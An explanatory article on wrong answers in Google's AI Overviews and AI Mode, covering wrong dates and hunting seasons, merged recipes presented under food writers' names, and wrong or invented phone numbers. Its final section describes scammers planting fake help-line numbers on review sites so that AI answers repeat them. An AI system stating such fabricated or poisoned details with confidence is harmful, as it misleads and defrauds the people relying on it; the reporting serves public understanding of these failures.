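# Wrong answers in AI search overviews: dates, times, recipes and other everyday facts

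## What is an AI overview, and how is it made?

An AI overview is a short summary that a language model writes and a search engine shows above its ordinary results. A language model is a program that has learned to produce fluent text from very large amounts of existing text. Google calls its version AI Overviews. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a summary at or near the top of the page, written by Google's Gemini models from web pages, with links to the sources. People see these summaries when they look up a shop's closing time, a cooking temperature or the date of a parade. Sometimes the answer is wrong, and its wording gives no sign of that. Most of the evidence on such errors concerns Google and may not apply to other search engines.

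### One search, step by step

Suppose someone in a small American town types "when does the town fireworks start" into Google on the afternoon of July 4. Google does not publish the full workings of its system, but it has outlined what happens next.

The software first determines whether to show an overview. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions. The overview should add something to the rest of the results page, and Google's systems should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google also tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and off data voids, which are queries for which the web holds little or no good information. If a search fails these checks, the reader gets links without a summary. This is one form of abstention. The other is when the model declines to answer. The trigger rate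 is the share of searches that produce an overview. Full questions produce overviews far more often than keywords, so the fireworks search is likely to produce one.

The system needs pages to write an overview from. It may search for the words as typed, or it may use what Google calls query fan-out, issuing several related searches at once on different parts of the question and in different data sources, then pooling the results. For the fireworks, these might be searches for the town's July 4 programme, the parks department's calendar and the local paper's holiday listings, though a question this plain may need only one search. In March 2025 Google described fan-out in connection with AI Mode, its separate conversational form of search, and it has since used the term more widely. In November 2026 Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, spoke of "our query fan-out technique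 in Search", in remarks that Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reprinted.

Google chooses among the pages largely with the ranking systems that already order its ordinary results. It built those systems into the overview, along with its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. In a CNN podcast passage that appears in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026), Stein said that an overview draws on and links to information "that others have found very helpful for that question in the past". That is a sensible guide when the answer is settled, but less so for the fireworks, because the page that helped people last July gives last July's time. Such a page is stale, meaning that it was once right but no longer is.

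A language model then uses the question and text from the chosen pages to write a summary a few sentences long. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026), Google began sending its hardest questions to a stronger model in January 2026 and left the rest with the usual one. A question about when a fireworks show starts is presumably simple enough to go to the usual model.

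In the last step, Google attaches links intended to lead to pages that support what the overview states and to let the reader find out more. Google's 2025 document explains that in AI Mode the models can find more supporting pages while they are still producing the answer. Google also keeps changing how the links look. Most recently, in October 2026, Budaraju (2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources for both AI Overviews and AI Mode in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*.

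### Retrieval, grounding and hallucination

The general name for this method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software first fetches documents, and a language model then writes its answer from them. The method is meant to make up for the limits of what a model learns in training, which is patchy on small or local matters and stops at some past date. For example, a model trained in 2025 could not have learned when a town will light its 2026 fireworks if the town had not yet set the time.

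A small test from November 2026 shows how much the fetched pages contribute. The search-marketing firm DEJAN asked Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google had just made the default model in AI Mode, about the firm itself. *Google's AI Mode model knows little on its own* reports that the model, working from memory, guessed the firm's business from its web address and named none of its products. Given search results or the firm's home page, it described the firm correctly. DEJAN tested only AI Mode's model, and only on questions about itself, so the results don't give an error rate. But a small marketing firm is a fair stand-in for a village fête or a corner bakery, because it has a page on the web and the model can recall almost nothing about it without search.

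Grounding means tying an answer to retrieved sources that are meant to support it, and it can be done well or badly. Suppose a town's notice lists this year's fireworks at 9:30 pm, while last year's programme, still online, lists them at 9:00. An answer about this year's start time is well grounded if it relies on the notice and badly grounded if it relies on the old programme.

A hallucination is a confident false statement by a language model, such as an overview that gives the time as 9:45 when none of the source pages do. Many people would also use the word for an overview that gives 9:00 because the system fetched last year's programme. Others reserve it for statements found in no source, so they would not apply it to a time the model copied accurately from an outdated page. Grounding can fail even when the answer is right. If the overview gives the correct time, 9:30, but links only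 to a page about parking, the time is an unsupported claim, meaning a statement that the cited pages do not back, whether or not it is true.

The distinction matters for judging what Google has promised, though it hardly matters to the family on the grass at nine o'clock. Google's main assurance is about hallucination, and Google can keep that promise in the narrow sense while its overviews still give last year's time.

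### Overviews, snippets, panels and chatbots

Google's results page shows several kinds of ready-made answer, and people often confuse them when they complain about one. The featured snippet, which is older than the AI overview, is a passage that Google's software picks from a single web page and quotes above the results, next to the page's name. A person usually wrote the passage. If a snippet gives the wrong time for a fireworks show, either the page gave the wrong time or the passage was about something else. In an overview, a model writes the text in its own words and may combine several pages, so it can introduce a mistake even when each page is correct.

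Other answers come from structured data, facts stored in labelled fields rather than in running text. A shop's listing has a field for its Tuesday closing time, and a panel beside the results can display that field without generating a sentence. The panel will be wrong if the field is wrong, for instance because the owner forgot to enter holiday hours. Panels and overviews are not entirely separate, since overviews use the Knowledge Graph as well as web pages.

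AI Mode is a different way of searching, in which the AI answer is the main result and the user can ask follow-up questions, with the earlier ones kept as context. Google's *Just ask anything*, from January 2026, describes the contrast as "a quick snapshot when you need it, and deeper conversation when you want it". Google said in 2025 that AI Mode used more advanced models and newer techniques than AI Overviews, so the same query would probably produce different answers and links in each. A test of one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

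Google has since connected AI overviews more closely with AI Mode. A user can now ask a follow-up question from an overview and continue in AI Mode. Google's *A new era for AI Search* described this feature in May 2026 as live worldwide on desktop and mobile. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had merged the two into "one seamless Search experience". Someone who reports that "Google's AI" gave a wrong date may therefore not know which one they used.

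A stand-alone chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's own Gemini app, is separate from the search page. It can answer from its training alone, although the common ones can also search the web. Chatbots are also very popular. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The overview differs from a chatbot less in its technology than in how it reaches people. People choose to open a chatbot, but an overview appears above the links when they search, under the name of a company they have used for years to find things out.

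### From 2023 to late 2026

Google announced the forerunner of AI Overviews, the Search Generative Experience, in May 2023 and tested it with volunteers. It already relied on Google's core ranking systems, which the company presented as a partial remedy for hallucination. In May 2024 Google renamed the feature AI Overviews and released it to everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks people were sharing screenshots of strange answers. Some were faked, but others were real, including the advice to put glue on pizza. Google published an explanation and made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, and showed fewer overviews for the kinds of query where they had not helped.

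None of this slowed the product for long. By March 2025 Google counted more than a billion users of AI Overviews. Its latest figure, for June 2026, is over 2.5 billion a month, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. The figure counts people who see overviews when they use Search, whether or not they wanted or read them.

AI Mode came later and rolled out faster. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google launched it as an experiment for paying subscribers in March 2025 and opened it to all US users on May 20. Google expanded it to over 40 more countries in October 2025, and by May 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users.

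Google has changed the model behind its AI search features several times, which makes it hard to tell whether an old test still applies. Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews worldwide in January 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default in AI Mode in May. On November 12, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced that Google was bringing that model to Search globally. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that Hydrogen is the default in AI Mode, but that Google uses it in AI Overviews only for the hardest questions. Google's page about Search also lists another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, for people's "toughest tasks".

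Gemini 3 is the last model that Google clearly named in these announcements for the ordinary overview, the kind that would answer the fireworks question. But PPC Land took the May change to cover all of Search, so the current model could well be newer. Either way, any error rate from 2024 or 2025 describes an older system.

Brave Search, DuckDuckGo and Microsoft's Bing also show AI-written answers with links above or beside their results for some queries. They differ from Google in their models, the web pages they index and how often the answers appear.

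### Google's case for the design

Google gave its fullest defence of AI Overviews at the end of May 2024, during the embarrassment over the screenshots. It argued that overviews "work very differently than chatbots" because they do not merely generate text from training data. The model works inside the ranking systems and carries out ordinary search tasks, such as finding relevant, high-quality pages. Google said that it built overviews "to only show information that is backed up by top web results", and that they therefore generally do not hallucinate or invent things as other products based on language models might.

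The company acknowledged that overviews make errors but attributed most of them to other causes: the system misreads the query, it misses a nuance of language on a web page, or the web has little good information to offer. It added that other search features have these problems too, and that in its own tests overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. The post gives no accuracy figure for either. It does report content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an overview, but that figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content, not factual errors such as a wrong start time.

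The 2025 document repeats the argument and adds that Google sets a higher standard for supporting pages on health, money and other subjects where bad information can do serious harm. For many of these searches, the overview also advises the reader to check the information or consult an expert. Google says that in training AI Mode, it also rewards the model for statements that are more likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. In the same document, Google acknowledges that AI Mode may in rare cases "confidently present information that is inaccurate", and that both products can misinterpret a page or miss its context. Stein gave everyday examples in January 2026: a page about one brand may mention another, or a popular review may contradict the manufacturer's site, and the system has to choose one.

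This is a reasonable account of the design, and the DEJAN test fits it, since a model does far better with the right page than without it. But the assurance is only that a top web result supports each statement, which doesn't ensure that the page is current. An overview that takes 9:00 pm from last year's official programme meets that requirement and still sends the family to the park half an hour early.

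Google has a separate approach to facts that change quickly: it tries to withhold the overview. In 2024 it wrote that it aimed not to show overviews for hard news, "where freshness and factuality are important". In 2025 it said overviews "may not appear" on topics where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical, and gave current events and breaking stories as examples. "May not" is a weak commitment, and the examples are all news. Neither statement rules out overviews about fireworks, swimming-pool hours or the date of a school fair, which change every year and sometimes on the day, but which hardly anyone would call breaking stories.

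## What do wrong answers about dates, times and schedules look like?

For a few days in May 2025, Google's AI Overviews got the current year wrong. The mistake did little harm because anyone who saw it knew the correct year. But reporters and search specialists repeated the query often enough to leave a good record of how such an error behaves. Wrong answers about hunting season dates are also on record, because some of the people who relied on them got tickets.

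### The current date

A Reddit user typed "Is it 2025?" into Google, and the overview gave the right day and month but the wrong year, 2024. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) covered the post on May 28, after its writer tried the search and got the same wrong year. Google's standard warning, "AI responses may include mistakes", appeared only when the reader clicked "Show more". The rest of the box looked blank, so few people would have had a reason to click.

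The next day, a Thursday, Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) tried the days of the week as well and collected screenshots from people who work in search marketing. Between them the two sites recorded these results:

| Search | What Google showed | Verdict | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it 2025? | An overview giving the year as 2024 | Wrong | Android Authority |
| Is it 2025? | An overview giving May 28, 2024, with "a calendar" as its authority | Wrong year | Search Engine Land |
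| Is it 2025? | An overview stating that it was and was not 2025 | Contradictory | Search Engine Land |
| What year is it? | No overview, only "2025" in a snippet | Right | Android Authority |
| Is it Tuesday? | An overview giving the day as Wednesday, May 29 | Right date, wrong weekday | Search Engine Land |
| Is it Friday? | An answer that Friday was the next day | Right | Search Engine Land |
| Is it Wednesday? Is it Thursday? | No overview | No answer to judge | Search Engine Land |
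| Is it 2021? | An answer of no, with May 27 as the current date | Right about the year, two days out on the date | Search Engine Land |

Some of these may be the same mistake in different forms. May 29 fell on a Wednesday in 2024, so an overview that called it Wednesday gave the correct weekday for the wrong year. That can't explain all the answers, though, since the Friday answer was right for 2025 and the 2021 answer was off by two days.

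The gaps in the table are also odd, since Google's policy is to withhold an overview when its systems lack confidence in it. There is no obvious reason for more confidence about Tuesday than about Thursday, and the Tuesday answer was wrong. One version of that answer included a source link, but when Search Engine Land's writer clicked it, it opened Google's homepage, which had nothing about the day of the week.

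Google corrected the year late on Thursday, May 29, according to BusinessGhana's *Google fixes bug that led AI Overviews to say it's now 2024*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story. The company did not give a specific cause when asked. It told reporters that the "vast majority" of overviews are helpful and factual, and that it was "actively working on an update to address this type of issue". On May 30, Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025) confirmed that the overview now gave the right year. Readers could also see the warning about mistakes without clicking. The source that the overview cited still changed from one attempt to the next.

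Eric Hal Schwartz (2025), in *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes*, repeated the query after Google had announced the correction and still got 2024 around a tenth of the time. One reply read: "No, it is not 2025. The current year is 2025." The correct replies gave the year "according to the provided information", although Schwartz had provided none. He took this as a sign of a manual patch, but it would also fit a system that had begun to give the model the date along with the question.

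Schwartz's estimate of one in ten is one person's impression, not a careful count. But if one answer in ten is wrong and each attempt is independent, a person who runs the search five times has about a 59% chance of seeing only right answers. A single check therefore proves little, and a user who reports an error and a Google employee who can't reproduce it may both be describing the product accurately.

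Google had promised an update for "this type of issue", but errors of this type came back. Government Technology's *Does AI know that 1995 was 30 years ago?* described overviews that gave inconsistent answers about how long ago 1995 was. In early January 2026, a user on X asked Google "is it 2027 next year" and posted a screenshot of the overview's reply: "No, 2027 is not next year. 2026 is next year." That answer had been correct until the end of 2025. Firstpost's *‘2026 is next year’* (2026) covered the error on January 7.

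The screenshot spread widely after Elon Musk, whose company makes a rival AI model, replied "Room for improvement". Halder also reports in *2026 Is Next Year* that a Google spokesperson described the vast majority of overviews as "highly factual". The spokesperson pointed to AI Mode, which ran on Google's latest Gemini models, and said more of its results would reach AI Overviews over time. Google switched overviews to Gemini 3 that month, and it is unclear from the screenshot whether the old model or the new one made the mistake.

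Models from other companies can make the same mistake. On January 15, Futurism (2026) got the same wrong answer from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, though the model reconsidered partway through its reply and ended with the right year. The mistake comes from how language models handle dates, so a better web page would not necessarily have helped.

### The start of a season

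The opening day of duck season is harder to check from memory than the current year. In October 2025, wardens in southeast Idaho caught a waterfowl hunter out a day early, and the hunter told them the date had come from an online search. According to AI Incident Database's *Ain’t nothing like the real thing* (2025), which reproduces a Spokesman-Review article, the wardens found that the search had returned an AI answer based on a failed proposal rather than the final rules, which gave a different date.

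In *Artificial Intelligence Fools Hunters Into Shooting Ducks On The Wrong Day*, Roger Phillips, spokesman for the Idaho Department of Fish and Game, told Heinz (2025) that staff had done "a deep dive" and found the wrong dates in material from commission meetings. Someone had proposed those dates, but the commission chose others. The proposal stayed online, and it would have shared much of its wording with the real rule, including the species, the hunting area and "opening day". The overview's date therefore came from a relevant document, but it had never been the law.

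The accounts of this case don't fully match. Heinz wrote of "a few citations" in Idaho that autumn, including some to duck hunters, and named Google as the search engine. In Outdoor Life's *‘AI Told Me Duck Season Was Open’*, Phillips mentioned one duck hunter and other citations for similar reasons, and did not consider the problem widespread. He also couldn't be certain whether the hunter had made an honest mistake or was using AI as an excuse. The story is at least plausible, since wardens did find the wrong date in an AI answer. But a hunter who wants to start a day early also has a reason to stop searching after finding a convenient date.

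Idaho staff then tested other searches and found a handful of further errors. For example, a search for the fishing rules on an Idaho river brought up rules for a river with a similar name in Arkansas.

The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *AI-generated information can be inaccurate* warned that search results were presenting failed bills from the state legislature's website as current law, and that some results directly contradicted the actual rules. The department learned of the problem from a member of the public who had seen a printout of a "completely inaccurate" overview of hunting rules pinned to a local bulletin board. Department spokeswoman Amanda Fry told Outdoor Life that she knew of no Wyoming hunter who had received a citation after relying on AI.

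Bad information about hunting and fishing seasons is older than AI overviews. Alan Myers, a police captain with Washington state's wildlife agency, told the Spokesman-Review that he had not heard of any violations there involving AI, but he recalled hunters and anglers who had blamed an ordinary search result or something on social media. Readers once had to open the page with the proposal on it, where they might have noticed the word "proposed" at the top, but an overview can give them the date without that heading.

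The Alaska case of September 2026 has better evidence than the Idaho one. Christina Weaver of Kodiak searched Google for "Alaska snipe season". The snipe is a small, long-billed marsh bird that people hunt. The overview at the top of the results gave September 1 as the start of the season, and Weaver shot three Wilson's snipes that month.

Weaver then learned that the general waterfowl season did not begin until October 8, and correctly suspected that she had broken the law. September 1 is the right date for some regions of Alaska but not for Kodiak (Wilkins, 2026, *Woman Calls Police on Herself*). She reported herself to a state wildlife officer. "I feel terrible, and I have a lot of shame with it," she said afterwards.

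The officer searched for "snipe season" himself and got a similar answer. He recorded this in an affidavit, but added that Weaver would have found the legal dates if she had done more research. The state cited her anyway. The fine was $150, according to *Παρανόμησε λόγω του Gemini! Όταν το κατάλαβε, κατήγγειλε τον εαυτό της* (Amprazis, 2026), an article on a Greek technology site. *Misleading Google AI instructions cause Kodiak woman to be cited* (Brooks, 2026), the Alaska Beacon's report on the case, quotes a spokesman for the state's Department of Public Safety who expected to see "more of this type of thing in the future".

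Weaver's account is easier to believe than the Idaho hunter's, and few complaints about AI overviews are as well supported. She came forward before anyone had caught her, so she didn't need an excuse, and an official repeated the search and recorded the result in a legal document.

The error is also harder to spot than Idaho's, because September 1 does appear in Alaska's current rules. A cautious person who checked them could have found the date and felt reassured. But the overview didn't say that the date depends on where in the state you hunt. Weaver's query named only Alaska, so no single date could have answered it properly. A useful reply would have listed the regions or told her to look up her own.

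The International Hunter Education Association has built a chatbot, Scout, that searches only the rulebooks of the state the user picks from a menu. It cites the pages it used and displays the booklet below its answer. Limiting the search to one state ought to prevent a mix-up between Idaho and Arkansas, but it might not have helped Weaver, who had the wrong part of the right state.

In all these cases, the person who searched bears the risk. "Hunters and anglers are accountable for following published rules and regulations," Aaron Kerr, Wyoming's law enforcement supervisor for game and fish, said in the department's notice. Phillips compared blaming AI to telling an officer that a friend had given you the wrong trout limit.

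### The time of an event

Wyoming officials warned in their notice that the errors might extend beyond hunting rules to other information, and mentioned the updates the department posts on opening and closing dates, access to public land, and events. Scott Weber, an experienced Wyoming hunter, told Heinz he had seen a search return the wrong year for when wolf hunting became legal in the state. He also warned against relying on AI for sunrise and sunset times, which determine when in the day a hunter may legally shoot, but gave no example of an overview getting them wrong.

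Phillips thinks hunters bring the habit with them from ordinary life. He told the Spokesman-Review that he uses Google to check whether a restaurant will still be open. Outdoor Life advised that people can keep asking AI about restaurants and sports teams but should go to the official source for hunting rules. That advice is sensible because finding a restaurant closed is less serious than getting a citation, but it isn't evidence that overviews are more accurate about restaurants.

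A wrong closing time or kick-off time is much less likely to reach the news than a wrong hunting date, even if it happens more often. Weaver's mistake led to an affidavit and a fine, which a reporter could look up. The family that arrives at the park after the fireworks have ended has no such record. They may not blame the overview either, because shows sometimes start early, buses run late and shops close for funerals. A business has more reason to complain, as when an overview gave a bakery a false closing date, but it has to find out about the answer first.

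The answer may also have changed by the time anyone checks it. Android Authority's writer got different wrong replies to "Is it 2025?" on different attempts, and Eric Hal Schwartz got both right and wrong replies in the same round of tests. A person who missed a train because of an overview would struggle to prove it without a screenshot.

News coverage also favours mistakes that every reader can recognise. An overview that gives the wrong year is funny in any country, so it is more likely to be reported than one that gives the wrong closing time for a local swimming pool, which matters only to the people who use it. The published cases therefore lean towards the absurd and the illegal, and they are a poor guide to which kinds of date are most often wrong.

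Voting deadlines are the most worrying example, because a voter who is told the registration deadline is a day later than it is may not discover the mistake until it is too late to register. But election offices, like wildlife agencies, have staff who answer the public's questions and might notice a pattern.

### Similar errors from chatbots

Several well-known stories about AI and wrong dates concern products other than AI search overviews. In July 2024, OpenAI released a promotional video for SearchGPT, its prototype search tool. One example OpenAI chose for the video was An Appalachian Summer Festival in Boone, North Carolina, and the AI Incident Database's *SearchGPT Reportedly Misleads Users with Incorrect Festival Dates in Demo* records that the tool gave the wrong dates for it.

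In another case, tourists went to Jurilovca, a village in Romania, for a festival of borș, a sour soup, that was not being held that year. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* puts their number in the thousands and attributes the mistake to ChatGPT and other AI systems, which had confirmed that the festival was on. The figure should be treated with some caution because the entry comes from an automated monitor of AI incidents and an AI system wrote the summary. Still, the mistake is a familiar one. An annual event leaves years of web pages behind it, while a cancellation may leave one short notice or none.

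Rescuers also had to help three novice hikers on Mount Shasta in California. Williams (2026), in *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued*, reported on September 4 that they had used Google's Gemini to help plan the trip. They used a chatbot to help plan a whole trip rather than search for one date, so the case shows little about overviews, except that people will act on an AI answer even when a mistake could be dangerous.

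### From the overview to the diary

Google may soon let people add events to their calendars from AI overviews. On October 2, 2026, Khushal Bherwani, who posts about changes to Google's search pages, shared a screenshot of an overview with an "add to calendar" link beside an event's date. The link disappeared when he refreshed the page. Barry Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Testing Add To Calendar Feature*, described the feature as a test but could not get the link to appear. A second person posted a screenshot on October 5, but described the feature as part of AI Mode. Google often tests features that it never releases, and this may be one of them.

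While trying to reproduce the link, Schwartz got a slightly different overview each time he refreshed the page. If the date is among the details that vary, the calendar will save whichever one was on the screen when the user clicked. Someone who reads a wrong date in an overview can also see the warning about mistakes and the links to the sources. A calendar reminder three weeks later may show only the event's name and time, like the reminder for any other appointment.

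## What goes wrong with recipes, phone numbers and other practical facts?

The figures in a recipe depend on one another, so an overview that combines figures from different good recipes can produce one that doesn't work. The liquid has to suit the flour, the tin has to suit the amount of batter, and the oven temperature and baking time have to suit the depth of batter in that tin. By contrast, an overview that gives 9:00 for fireworks that begin at 9:30 can be fixed by changing one figure.

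### How two good recipes make a bad one

This example is an illustration, not a recorded case. One food writer publishes a plain loaf, and another publishes muffins that use half as much of the same batter. Both recipes work. An AI summary then takes the flour and the tin from the loaf recipe, and the milk and the baking time from the muffin recipe. (The eggs, butter and sugar are left out to keep the arithmetic short.)

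| | Loaf | Muffins | Merged version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flour | 300 g | 150 g | 300 g |
| Milk | 240 ml | 120 ml | 120 ml |
| Milk per 100 g of flour | 80 ml | 80 ml | 40 ml |
| Tin | One loaf tin | Six muffin cups | One loaf tin |
| Time at 180°C | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

The merged mixture has half the milk it needs and will be closer to a dough than a batter. An experienced baker might notice and fix the texture by adding more milk, but the baking time would still be 40 minutes too short, leaving the loaf raw in the middle.

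The merged recipe would call for 300 g of flour, 120 ml of milk and 20 minutes of baking at 180°C. Each figure is on one of the two writers' pages, and the overview could link to both. A reader who checked the figures one at a time would find no mistake.

### Glue on pizza

The most famous cooking error in an AI overview appeared in May 2024, soon after Google released AI Overviews across the United States. To keep cheese from sliding off a pizza, the overview advised users to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Fortune (2024) traced the advice to what seemed to be an 11-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit. 404 Media attributed the idea to a Reddit user called "Fucksmith" and added that Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year.

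Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums" in *AI Overviews*, its post at the end of that month. The search step had picked a joke as a source and the model repeated it as advice, so this was not a hallucination in the narrow sense. Google also defended forums as a good source of first-hand information, which is fair, especially for cooking. Someone who has made a dish 20 times may know more about it than you can find on a polished recipe page.

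Google wrote that it works on updates that help with many queries at once, rather than only fixing them one by one. It limited satire and misleading forum posts, without excluding forums altogether, and improved its detection of nonsensical queries.

Overviews may also have become rarer. Fortune (2024) reported in June that, according to the content marketing company BrightEdge, the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures and said BrightEdge's queries were not representative of its traffic.

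According to the same Fortune article, The Verge found that the glue answer could still appear after the first repairs when someone asked Google how much glue to put on a pizza. The answer now cited coverage of the original mistake. Hardly anyone who hadn't heard the story would type that question, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary cooking searches, but it shows that articles about an error can become new sources for it.

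### Recipes under someone else's name

By late 2025 food writers were complaining about AI recipes that looked normal but were wrong. Eb Gargano, who runs the site Easy Peasy Foodie, found an AI version of her Christmas cake recipe that had instructions to bake a 6-inch cake for three to four hours at 160°C. Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers* quotes her as saying, "You'd end up with charcoal!" The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes Google's summaries as stitched together from her work and other people's.

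Three to four hours is normal for a large fruit cake in a slightly cooler oven, so the figure may have come from a recipe for a bigger tin. A 6-inch round tin has less than half the area of a 9-inch one. If the figure did come from such a recipe, the error is the same as the one in the table above, except that the cake burns instead of staying raw.

Google told Bloomberg, according to Search Engine Land, that overviews were "a helpful starting point" and that cooks were still visiting the recipe sites. The bloggers disagreed, and many reported that their traffic from Google had fallen by between 30% and 80%. Because they earn their living from those visits, they have a reason to publicise bad AI recipes and may overstate the scale of the problem, but anyone who bakes can judge the Christmas cake recipe without relying on them.

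The most persistent critics have been Adam and Joanne Gallagher of the recipe site Inspired Taste, who call the merged versions "Frankenstein recipes". In an NPR interview on Iowa Public Radio (2026), Adam Gallagher described models taking ingredients from Inspired Taste "and then a little bit from Love and Lemons", another food site. He inferred this from the recipes he had seen, not from knowledge of Google's software, but it fits Google's account of pooling results from several searches. The Gallaghers' main objection is that a merged recipe may carry their name and photographs, even when someone has searched for Inspired Taste specifically.

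In February 2026 they made one of these recipes on video, a key lime pie that AI Mode had presented as theirs. PPC Land compared its filling with the one in their real recipe, which has five egg yolks, lime zest and juice, sugar, cream and one can of sweetened condensed milk. AI Mode's version also had five yolks, but it had two cans of condensed milk, less lime juice, and no zest, sugar or cream.

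Two cans of condensed milk can work, and McKenney's *Key Lime Pie Recipe* also uses two. But according to The Pancake Princess, a site that bakes competing recipes side by side, McKenney's pie has twice the lime juice of a standard recipe as well as twice the condensed milk. AI Mode doubled the milk and cut the juice, leaving less than half as much juice per can as in the Gallaghers' pie. Leaving out the sugar makes some sense with so much condensed milk, but the filling would still be far sweeter and less sharp than theirs.

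The pie was edible, but the Gallaghers had picked a version that would be, and said they had been tempted to choose one that "ended in complete disaster". Glenn Gabe, a search consultant who sympathised with them, asked whether the pie was really bad or close to the original, and they preferred to talk about the bigger picture. The video is good evidence that AI Mode changed their recipe and left their name on it, but weaker evidence of how bad such recipes usually are.

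The couple searched many times and got almost as many different recipes, and Gabe got yet another. A cook whose pie fails may not be able to find the same instructions again. Google's answers to questions about the year also changed from one attempt to the next.

The pie recipe came from AI Mode, and the evidence about recipes in the overviews themselves is less detailed. Besides Gargano's cake, there is an account from Joe Youngblood, a marketing analyst quoted by PPC Land, who cooked from an overview and said he would never do so again. He wrote that it "wasn't good at all" but didn't name the dish.

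### Google's changes to recipe results

PPC Land reported that Adam Gallagher raised the complaint with Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, in a public post on December 2, 2025. Later that month, Search Engine Roundtable wrote that Google had not commented on the altered recipes. But Gabe repeated several of the searches on December 30 and no longer saw the altered recipes.

The pie showed that the problem persisted in AI Mode. In March 2026 Google's Robby Stein acknowledged "feedback on recipe results in AI Mode". People who searched for meal ideas could now tap on a dish to see links to recipe sites, but Search Engine Roundtable doubted this would resolve the problem. The next day, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Recipe Widget Sucks Searchers Into AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026) reported a new complaint from Inspired Taste. It said Google was testing a box in the main results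 that led people into AI Mode, where full recipes "riddled with errors" were still the default.

Google made a second change at the end of June. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Improves Links For Recipes, Again* (2026) describes prominent links at the top of AI Mode's answers, with the creator's name, the recipe's ratings and the number of ingredients. Food writers were still wary, according to Android Authority's *Google tweaks AI Mode to highlight recipe creators* (2026).

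Better links make the tested recipe easier to find, but they don't correct an overview that merges different recipes. Leaving the method and cooking time out of the overview may do more for accuracy, because it then can't combine one writer's method with another's cooking time. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Makes Recipe Results More Publisher Friendly*, Adam Gallagher reported that the overview for "inspired taste pork loin" now appeared further down the page and listed only key ingredients, though he still had trouble with the links to his recipe page.

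### Wrong phone numbers

A phone number is simpler than a recipe, but every digit has to be right. In June 2025, people who searched Google for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the number of the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. He began receiving voicemails such as "There's somebody driving erratically on the highway". Mitchell told AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* that the number was not anywhere else on the internet and that, as far as she could deduce, Google's AI had made it up.

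She is probably right that the number did not come from a web page about the police, though it is hard to prove that a number appears nowhere online. The model might have reproduced it from its training data instead of inventing it. Gizmodo (2026) describes concern that chatbots do this, and mentions a software developer in Israel who got customer service calls after Google's Gemini chatbot gave out his number.

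Google repeated to AARP its claim that overviews are about as accurate as older search features, and said it uses such errors to improve its systems. The older features did make similar mistakes. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Police Sergeant* (2015), an officer in Long Branch, New Jersey, complained that a search for his department's number returned the number for the police in neighbouring West Long Branch, so callers still reached a police department, though the wrong one.

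KTVQ's *Billings police* reports a similar problem in Billings, Montana, where police warned residents not to trust overviews for non-emergency numbers. When a reporter searched for "non-emergency number", the overview displayed several, all wrong. Overviews have also given wrong numbers for businesses. Windows Central's *I am aghast* describes a game developer who took an angry call meant for the studio Funcom because an overview had given his personal number as its main contact. He had left the studio more than eight years earlier. An old page linking him to the company might explain the error.

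### Numbers that scammers plant

People post other wrong numbers on the web so that overviews will pick them up. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the case of Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas. He needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice and couldn't find a number in Royal Caribbean's app, so he searched Google and called the one in the overview. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and pick-up points, and offered to waive a fee. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. Two bogus charges appeared the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

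The newspaper found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. On review sites and message boards, scammers list a number they control as a company's help line, often enough that search software treats it as genuine. The trick also worked on ordinary search results before AI overviews existed.

Google responded that its overviews and results effectively direct people to official numbers in common types of search. It said it had acted on several of the newspaper's examples and was working on "broader improvements to address rarer queries like these". Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, would prefer Google not to show overviews for business numbers. She and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst of search behaviour, also argued that Google already has vetted business details in its databases and should take numbers only from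 there. Structured data suits phone numbers well because they fit in a labelled field and don't need a model to write prose around them.

A database of phone numbers would need to allow for companies that don't have one. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service, who called a number from Google and reached someone who asked them to share their screen and accept a request for money. The company offers support only by chat, so the right answer was that it has no phone line. But a page that lists a fake number matches a search for one better than a page that lists none.

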